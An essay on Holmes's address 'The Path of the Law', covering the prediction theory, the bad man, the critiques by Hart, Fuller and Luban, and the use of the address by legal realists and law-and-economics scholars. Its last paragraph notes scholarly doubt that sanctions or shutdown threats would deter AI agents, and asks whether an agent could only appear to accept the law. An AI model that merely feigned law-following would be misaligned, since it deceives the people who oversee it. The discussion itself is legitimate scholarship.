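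H. L. A. Hart's version of the objection applies to routine cases as well as new ones. Hart argued that a judge who punishes someone takes the rule as a guide and the breach as the reason for the punishment. A spectator may regard the rule as a sign that judges are likely to punish people who break it, but the judge does not. This is a serious objection to prediction as a definition of law, because a judge looking for the law cannot find it in a forecast of the judge's own conduct. It does not affect prediction as a description of legal advice. Grey stresses that Holmes never expected judges to decide by prediction alone, because he told them to weigh social advantage and said in 1899 that doubtful cases required them to exercise "the sovereign prerogative of choice".

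A trial judge is in a different position, because he can try to predict what a higher court will do. Suppose a lawyer thinks her client has an 80 percent chance of losing at trial and, if he loses, a 75 percent chance of winning on appeal. Assuming the other side won't appeal a loss, the client has a 20 percent chance of having to pay in the end (0.8 × 0.25). He can use that figure to decide whether to settle.

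But it is hard to say what the law was on the day of the trial. If law is what the trial court will do, the client probably owes the money. If it is what the last court will do, he probably does not. Holmes spoke of "the courts" without saying which, and the last court is the better choice, because a bad man cares about what he finally has to pay. This choice also lets Holmes explain the trial judge's mistake as a bad prediction of the appeal. But if the appeal judges reverse the judgment, they will say that the trial judge misread a statute or a precedent, not that he predicted badly, and they will need some way of reading it themselves.

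If law is a prediction of what courts will do, judges on the highest court have no higher court to predict. Rodes complains that Holmes defined law this way and then seemed to criticise courts for getting it wrong. Holmes did say in the address that "the highest courts seem to me to have floundered" because they lacked clear ideas about legal theory. This does not necessarily contradict his definition. He may have meant that the courts reasoned badly or made bad policy, and a prediction theorist can say either. But a prediction theorist cannot easily say that a final decision was mistaken about the law as it stood.

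H. L. A. Hart thought that people who equate law with what courts decide confuse a final decision with an infallible one. He compared a court to the official scorer in a game. The players have to accept the scorer's ruling, but he can still be wrong, because his job is to apply a scoring rule. If the only rule were that the score is whatever he says it is, they would be playing a different game. Someone betting on the match, whose position is much like the bad man's, would have every reason to study the scorer's habits, but the scorer would still need the rule to decide the score.

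Luban defends Holmes against the judge's problem, which he had himself used in four earlier publications. In 1997 he decided that it missed what Holmes had said. Holmes described the old law reports as "scattered prophecies of the past", and judges had written the decisions in them. On Luban's reading, a judge who lays down a rule is predicting that later judges will follow it. Later judges may overrule or distinguish it, so even the highest court can predict wrongly. For example, Chief Justice Wray's ruling that the parson was not liable without ill will would count as a failed prophecy, because later courts ruled the other way.

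This explains how a judge can make a mistake, but it gives him an odd reason for his decision. Holmes did not base his dissent in *Vegelahn v. Guntner* on a prediction that later judges would agree with him. Luban thinks Holmes could equate social advantage with where the law was heading because he revered whoever won life's struggles. Luban rejects that equation because siding with the winner is not the same as pursuing the good.

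### Predicting judges who use moral judgment

In his reply of March 1897, Jabez Fox also argued that Holmes was wrong about what lawyers have to predict. He saw no sign that the law had "cut loose from the moral standards of society", so he thought a lawyer could not safely assume that future judges would ignore morality. Lon Fuller developed the point in *The Law in Quest of Itself* (1940). He wrote that a bad man who wants to predict a judge's decision will have to ask how a disinterested person would view his conduct, and so learn to "look at the law through the eyes of a good man". In 1951 Henry Hart asked whether lawyers who want to predict decisions well must "confuse law and morals too" as long as judges do.

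Suppose, for example, that a factory owner wants to know whether he will be liable for negligence if an unfenced machine injures someone. Holmes would say that the law lets him choose between taking care and paying for the harm. Luban replies that this leaves the meaning of "negligent" unchanged. The owner still has to know what counts as careless, and a jury will decide that by asking what a reasonable person would have done.

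But predicting a moral judgment does not require sharing it. Luban notes that Holmes could have made his bad man an abolitionist before the Civil War who opposed the Fugitive Slave Act but did not want to risk its penalties. A lawyer advising such a client might have to follow a judge's reasoning in detail while thinking it monstrous. *Holmes's "Path of the Law" as Non-Analytic Jurisprudence* (Priel 2016) likewise says that the bad man estimates what other people think morality requires and need not work out what it really requires. Priel adds that in unclear cases this takes more than repeating accepted opinions, so the bad man may have to reason just as the good man does.

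Mark DeWolfe Howe, Holmes's biographer, conceded Fuller's point in 1951. He found it "inconceivable" that Holmes had wanted lawyers to ignore the influence of morality on judges and juries. He thought Holmes used the bad man only to dramatise the distinction between law and morals for students, and that if the image misled people, Holmes was guilty of an "artistic failure". This did not satisfy Henry Hart, who admired the second half of the address, where Holmes asks judges to consider social advantage, but thought it was inconsistent with the first. Howe answered that the halves belong together, because Holmes first weakened the influence of absolute morality on legal language and then asked lawyers and judges to think critically about the purposes of law.

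The objection limits Holmes's theory without refuting it. Holmes claimed to wash the idea of duty in "cynical acid" until only the operations of the law remained, but if judges use moral judgment, it is one of those operations and would remain too. His wish to banish moral words from the law also looks misguided. Luban points out that if courts reason from the moral meaning of a word, then on Holmes's own theory the word has that meaning in law, yet Holmes concluded that the courts were confused. The distinction between what a court will enforce and what is right still holds, because a judge's moral views may be mistaken, and even a judge who thinks people ought to keep their promises may award only damages when they do not.

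### Later theories read back into the address

Luban thinks later generations found their own ideas in Holmes, including H. L. A. Hart's view that law can be identified without asking whether it is morally good. Holmes did hold something like this view, but Luban considers his argument for it his weakest. Holmes pointed out that courts enforce immoral laws. Natural lawyers already knew this but deny that such laws are truly law, and Holmes assumed that enforcement settles the matter. Luban thinks Holmes argued better for narrower claims, such as that many civil duties offer a choice between complying and paying, and that the law judges people by outward conduct even when it uses words for states of mind. D'Amato (2009) argues in *Legal Realism Explains Nothing* that American legal realists misinterpreted the prediction theory.

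Priel reads the address as a history in three stages. Law begins mixed up with morality, becomes a body of inherited doctrine, and will eventually become a science of social ends and means. He thinks it is a mistake to look in the address for a theory of what law is at all times and places. Holmes set aside the question of where law comes from and mocked the search for a "useless quintessence of all systems". Priel blames the misreading partly on H. L. A. Hart and the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, whose influence turned legal philosophy away from history and towards the analysis of concepts. Readers trained in that approach took Holmes's remark about prophecies as a definition.

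Priel is right that Holmes showed little interest in a universal definition of law, which weakens objections that assume he offered one. But the three stages are largely Priel's reconstruction. He and Luban also take the title, "The Path of the Law", as a sign that Holmes was thinking about how law evolves, but this is weak evidence because the title came after the speech.

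## The influence of the address from legal realism to the present

The address had little effect at first. Law teaching, legal practice and judging carried on much as before, according to Seipp, and professors had no particular reason to recommend it. By 1930 Columbia Law School required new students to read it. One of them, Benjamin Kaplan, who later sat on Holmes's old court in Massachusetts, remembered reading it in mimeograph at a time when teachers were discarding the traditional casebooks. Kaplan and his friends were democratic socialists in the second year of the Great Depression. They liked the advice to think cynically about law, and they admired Holmes as a wounded Civil War veteran who had supported labour in dissent. Their picture of him was partly imagined, since he was not a socialist.

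Llewellyn (1934), in *On Philosophy in American Law*, remarked that a theory comes to life only when it serves people's needs. By 1930 the address served the needs of a group of law professors. They wanted to show that the rules judges recite do not fully explain their decisions, and Holmes, by then a famous Supreme Court justice, had said something similar decades earlier.

### The legal realists

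These professors were legal realists, who studied what courts do in practice and doubted that rules alone decide cases. Fuller (1934) wrote in *American Legal Realism* that the realists liked to trace their movement to Holmes's address. They agreed on little else, and Jerome Frank, Karl Llewellyn and Felix Cohen each took something different from the address.

Frank, in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), turned the prediction theory into a definition of law for one person and one set of facts. His main example closely follows a 1928 Supreme Court case. A family's taxi company had a contract with a railroad for the sole right to seek customers at a Kentucky station, but a rival sought customers there anyway. The family's lawyer warned them that Kentucky's courts would probably refuse to enforce the contract because it created a monopoly. Federal courts were likely to disagree, and they would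 hear a dispute between citizens of different states. So the family formed a new company in Tennessee, signed the contract again and sued in federal court. They won in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Frank concluded that until a court had ruled, there was no law about the contract, only lawyers' guesses.

The family had paid for the kind of forecast Holmes described. Holmes called that prophecy the law, but Frank called it "probable law" at best and thought actual law existed only once a court had decided the particular dispute. By that definition, most people have almost no actual law because nobody sues them. Holmes dissented in the 1928 case because he thought federal judges should follow Kentucky's judges on a question of Kentucky law. The Supreme Court adopted his view in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938).

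Frank also borrowed Holmes's remark that logic flatters a human longing for certainty and repose. He traced the longing to childhood, arguing that adults want from law the security that small children expect from their fathers, and therefore persuade themselves that judges never make law. He praised Holmes as a "completely adult jurist" who had outgrown this wish. The Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Jerome Frank on Oliver Wendell Holmes* dismisses the theory as "Freudian claptrap". The evidence is thin. For example, Frank diagnosed the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering from passages that compare the state to a family and trust in law to trust in God. Frank called the theory a partial explanation and listed fourteen others in an appendix, including economic interest, laziness and stupidity.

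In a preface to the 1949 printing, Frank said he had blundered by offering a definition of law at all. He divided the realists into rule skeptics, such as Llewellyn, and fact skeptics, such as himself. Rule skeptics thought that the "paper rules" in judges' opinions were poor guides to decisions, but that research could find "real rules" that would predict them better. Frank replied that they studied only appeals, where the facts are usually settled. At a trial, witnesses make mistakes or lie, and a judge or juror may distrust someone because of red hair or a high-pitched voice. The appeal court usually accepts the trial court's version of the facts. Frank therefore thought that nobody could predict most lawsuits before they began.

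Holmes had excluded such influences from his theory in 1872, but Frank thought they affected the outcome of too many cases to leave out. If he was right, a bad man who asks what will happen to him in court will often get no useful answer. But Frank conceded that able lawyers usually guess correctly when nobody disputes the facts. People also tend to settle, or never sue, when the outcome is obvious. The cases that reach trial are therefore unusually hard to predict, so they make the law look less certain than it is for someone deciding how to behave.

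Llewellyn, who taught at Columbia, widened Holmes's theory beyond courts. In *The Bramble Bush* (1930), lectures for new students, he wrote that what officials do about disputes is "the law itself". He counted sheriffs, clerks and jailers as officials. This definition fits the bad man's concerns better than Holmes's own, because a judgment doesn't hurt him if nobody enforces it. Llewellyn later regretted the phrase. *Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism and the Steadying Factors* describes his last full-length book, *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), as a substantial retreat towards the orthodox view of judging as reasoned and disciplined.

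Llewellyn also asked who needs legal certainty, and Fuller summarises the answer he gave in a book published in German in 1933. A lawyer wants to predict the decision, but most people guide their conduct by social norms and have never looked up the rule. Suppose two merchants both assume that goods arriving a day late still count as delivered. Their lawyers may be sure that a court would let the buyer refuse the goods, but the merchants will feel unfairly surprised by that ruling. For them, certainty means that the court will decide as a prudent merchant would have expected, so legal rules have to change as business habits do.

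This is an advance on Holmes, whose bad man consults a lawyer before he acts. But Fuller doubted that lay norms were as definite as Llewellyn supposed. Another realist, Underhill Moore, had tried to measure how closely banking law matched banks' practice. Holmes had hoped for this sort of research from "the man of statistics", but Fuller found Moore's results inconclusive despite an elaborate method.

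Fuller also gave the realists an argument they had neglected. Jabez Fox had warned in 1897 that judges who openly relied on policy would each follow a different philosopher. Fuller thought that openness could make decisions easier to predict. He compared judges who must justify a result in approved legal terms to medieval judges who could convict only on certain kinds of proof, chiefly a confession. The medieval judge made up his mind on other evidence and then used the rack to get the confession, much as the modern judge, in Fuller's comparison, reaches a result on practical grounds and then tortures the doctrine until it supports him. Sometimes the doctrine cannot be made to fit, and nobody can tell in advance whether the judge will follow it or his view of the facts. Fuller's point answers Fox only where judges already share the practical grounds. If one follows Mill and another Marx,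 openness will reveal their disagreement but won't make the next case easier to predict.

Felix Cohen took up Holmes's suspicion of legal language. His article *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach* (1935) begins with a German jurist who dreams of a heaven for legal theorists, where he meets concepts such as good faith and property "freed from all entangling alliances with human life." The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Lovely Little Legal Realist Rant* sets this passage beside Holmes's maxim "Think things, not words". Cohen's first example was a New York case in which the judges decided whether a Pennsylvania coal company could be sued in New York by asking whether it was "in" the state. Cohen objected that a corporation is not an object with a location. He thought the judges should have asked how hard it would be for injured people to sue elsewhere, and for companies to defend themselves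 far from home.

Holmes worried that moral words would mislead lawyers who took them in their everyday sense. Cohen thought purely legal words could mislead them just as badly. He disagreed with Frank about prediction, because he thought judges' decisions are fairly uniform and depend more on social forces than on individual personality.

Cohen was also bolder than Holmes about morality. Golding treats Cohen's *Ethical Systems and Legal Ideals* (1933) as the culmination of a critique of legal formalism that Holmes had begun around 1880. Cohen argued there that judging whether a law is good requires some theory of ethics. Holmes had told judges to weigh social advantage but had not said how to choose between competing ends. Cohen wanted to separate the law from moral judgment so that he could judge the law properly. In lesser-known writings, he condemned American courts for serving economic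 elites.

### The attacks of the 1940s

In June 1940 Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, said that as a law student at Yale he had learned that law was what the courts would do. Hitler said that law was what he himself did, and Hutchins thought neither doctrine was much better than the other.

From 1942 a group of Catholic scholars made the charge at greater length. Francis Lucey of Georgetown University wrote that, for Holmes, a law against murder or rape means only that the state will use force against people who commit them, not that the acts are wrong. Paul Gregg of Creighton University predicted that a totalitarian America would make Holmes one of its patron saints. Ben Palmer, a Minnesota lawyer, published "Hobbes, Holmes and Hitler" in the *American Bar Association Journal* in 1945. Palmer also complained, Seipp notes, that Holmes won followers by writing so well.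 By 1950 the newspaper columnist Westbrook Pegler was saying that Holmes had "no more morals than a pig".

Lucey had a point about duty, because if a legal duty is only a prediction, the law against murder does not, as law, imply that murder is wrong. But it does not follow that Holmes thought nothing was wrong, or that people should obey whoever holds power. In the address, Holmes argued that law and morals differ because courts enforce some laws that are wrong. That argument assumes that a person can condemn a law that is in force. Hitler claimed a right to command, whereas a lawyer who predicts a court's decision does not ask anyone to obey it. Someone who learned from Holmes that a Nazi decree was law would still have to decide what to do about it.

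Holmes does not help a person decide whether a law is too evil to obey. He doubted that people would agree on which laws were wrong, and he thought his method would work even on the rulings of a whimsical despot. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch argued in 1946 that legal positivism had left German lawyers defenceless against criminal laws. H. L. A. Hart replied in 1958 that people see their moral choice more clearly if they can say that a rule is law but too evil to obey. Radbruch's history is also doubtful, because Ingo Müller showed in *Hitler's Justice* that Nazi judges often stretched or ignored statutes to serve the regime. Strict attention to the law as written was therefore not their main failing.

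Stronger evidence against Holmes comes from outside the address. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) he upheld Virginia's plan to sterilise a young woman whom the state called feeble-minded, and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." The opinion is callous, but separating law from morality did not require it. A judge who accepted everything in the address could have ruled that the Constitution protected her.

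### Legal rules as prices

Scholars in law and economics, a movement that uses economic reasoning to explain and evaluate legal rules, received the address more favorably. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and one of the movement's founders, wrote in 1992 that the address "may be the best article-length work on law ever written." He later credited Holmes with foreseeing the rise of economics in legal scholarship. Gordon observes that, for readers who like this approach, the bad man is simply the rational man, who treats every legal rule as a price.

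The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. Suppose a factory owner can save $300 by dumping waste that does $500 of harm, and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. A $500 fine costs him only $125 on average, so he will dump the waste if he cares only about money. To make him pay for the full harm on average, the fine has to equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, or $2,000. He will then dump the waste only if doing so saves him more than $500.

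Becker's criminal is a more realistic egoist than Holmes's bad man, who does not consider his chances of escaping detection. But Becker assumes that higher penalties deter people, which Holmes regarded as an open question in 1897. He also treats some breaches as acceptable if the offender pays, and few people think of murder that way. Robert Cooter, an economist of law, proposed in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that the law should set prices where officials can measure the harm, and forbid conduct where they know more about how people ought to behave. In effect, he restored the distinction between a tax and a fine, which Holmes had thought meant nothing to the bad man.

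Gordon doubts that Holmes was an early member of the law and economics movement. Holmes worked hard on a utilitarian reform of tort law, but he did not think the common law evolved towards efficiency. He saw legal history as a struggle between groups driven by instinct, religion and the will to power as much as by self-interest. Economists could reasonably take the bad man and the call for statistics from the address, but their optimism about the common law did not come from it.

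The bad man also interested readers on the left. In "The Bad Man Revisited" (1973), the legal theorist William Twining proposed the address as a starting point for discussion between the new radical jurisprudence and the "bourgeois jurisprudence" that had dominated American legal thought since Holmes. The bad man suits this purpose because he did not make the law but is subject to it, and sees it as a striker or a tenant facing eviction might. Twining returned to him in "Other People's Power" (1997), a title that fairly describes how the law looks to such people.

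### The centennial dispute

Law reviews marked the address's centenary in 1997 with tributes. Alschuler (1997), in *The Descending Trail*, calls the address a destructive essay after quoting earlier admirers, including Phillip Johnson, who wrote in 1995 that it could be called "almost part of the Constitution".

Alschuler argued that Holmes's choice between a good man and a bad man leaves out a common reason for obeying the law, which is that many people will do their share if others do theirs. In a drought, a bad man waters his lawn when nobody is looking, and a saint might save water without any law. Most people will let their grass die as long as their neighbours do the same, and a law helps by making the shared arrangement known to everyone. This is a good objection to using the bad man as a guide to making laws, because a legislator who thought only of him would spend too much on penalties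 and too little on showing people that others comply.

Alschuler also reversed Holmes's definition, suggesting that law consists of the social settlements that a good person should regard as authoritative. He then argued that no theoretical definition of law can be any good, because the right answer depends on why someone wants to know. He acknowledged that most theorists want to know what people ought to obey, and that Holmes did not. This concession weakens his case, because Holmes's stated purpose was to help lawyers predict what courts would do.

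Gordon's centennial essay defends Holmes on this ground. Gordon reads the bad man as a perspective Holmes adopted only to analyse doctrine, and as a practical joke to wake up a complacent audience. He argues that Holmes cannot have thought law had no moral content, because Holmes called it the deposit of our moral life. Alschuler replies in a footnote that a person can recognise that moral feelings shape the law and still regard them as mere taste. He cites Holmes's letters, including one from 1919 in which Holmes admitted coming "devilish near to believing that might makes right."

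Alschuler is probably right about Holmes's outlook. But his best evidence comes from letters and ceremonial speeches, and people with very different outlooks have accepted the distinction between law and morals, including Bentham, who wanted it so that he could criticise the law. Gordon's reading fits Holmes's advice to students better, although the bad man was more than a joke, since Holmes was still recommending him to Frankfurter in 1915. But Gordon also found Holmes disappointing as a guide for lawyers, because Holmes urged them to defer to power even more than their role required.

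Weinberg (1997), in *Holmes' Failure*, argued that the bad man had kept Holmes from noticing plaintiffs who need something other than money. The bad man is always a potential defendant who wants to know what he may have to pay. A plaintiff whom the state prevents from voting needs an injunction, because money is of little use to her. Holmes had set injunctions aside as an exception in 1897, but twentieth-century courts used them to reform prisons, redraw electoral districts and desegregate schools.

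Holmes faced such a case in *Giles v. Harris* (1903), when a Black man asked the Supreme Court to make officials in Montgomery, Alabama, register him and others as voters. Holmes, writing for the majority, refused, and said that relief from a great political wrong had to come from the people of the state or from the political branches. Weinberg's criticism is stronger against Holmes's examples and his record as a judge than against the prediction theory. A voter can ask what the courts will do for her just as the bad man asks what they will do to him, even though the accurate answer in 1903 was that they would do nothing.

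### Recent uses

The Supreme Court used the bad man in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) to argue that the law should be predictable. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer on top of compensating the victims. An appeals court halved the sum. Justice David Souter wrote that penalties should be predictable enough for even Holmes's bad man to foresee the stakes, and the Court limited the award to about $507 million, the same amount as the compensation. Holmes had expected lawyers to predict whatever law they found, but Souter treated the bad man's difficulty in predicting juries, which Frank had thought incurable, as a reason to change the rule.

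Legal scholars now ask whether AI agents, programs that act with little human supervision, should obey the law only to avoid sanctions, as Holmes's bad man does, or accept it as a standard, which H. L. A. Hart called taking the internal point of view. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) doubts that threats to confiscate an agent's assets or shut it down would reliably deter it. Kolt sees advantages in agents that take the internal point of view, citing *Law-Following AI* (2025) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, but considers it an open question whether anyone can build an agent that accepts the law instead of behaving as though it did. Other scholars are more hopeful about Holmes's model.
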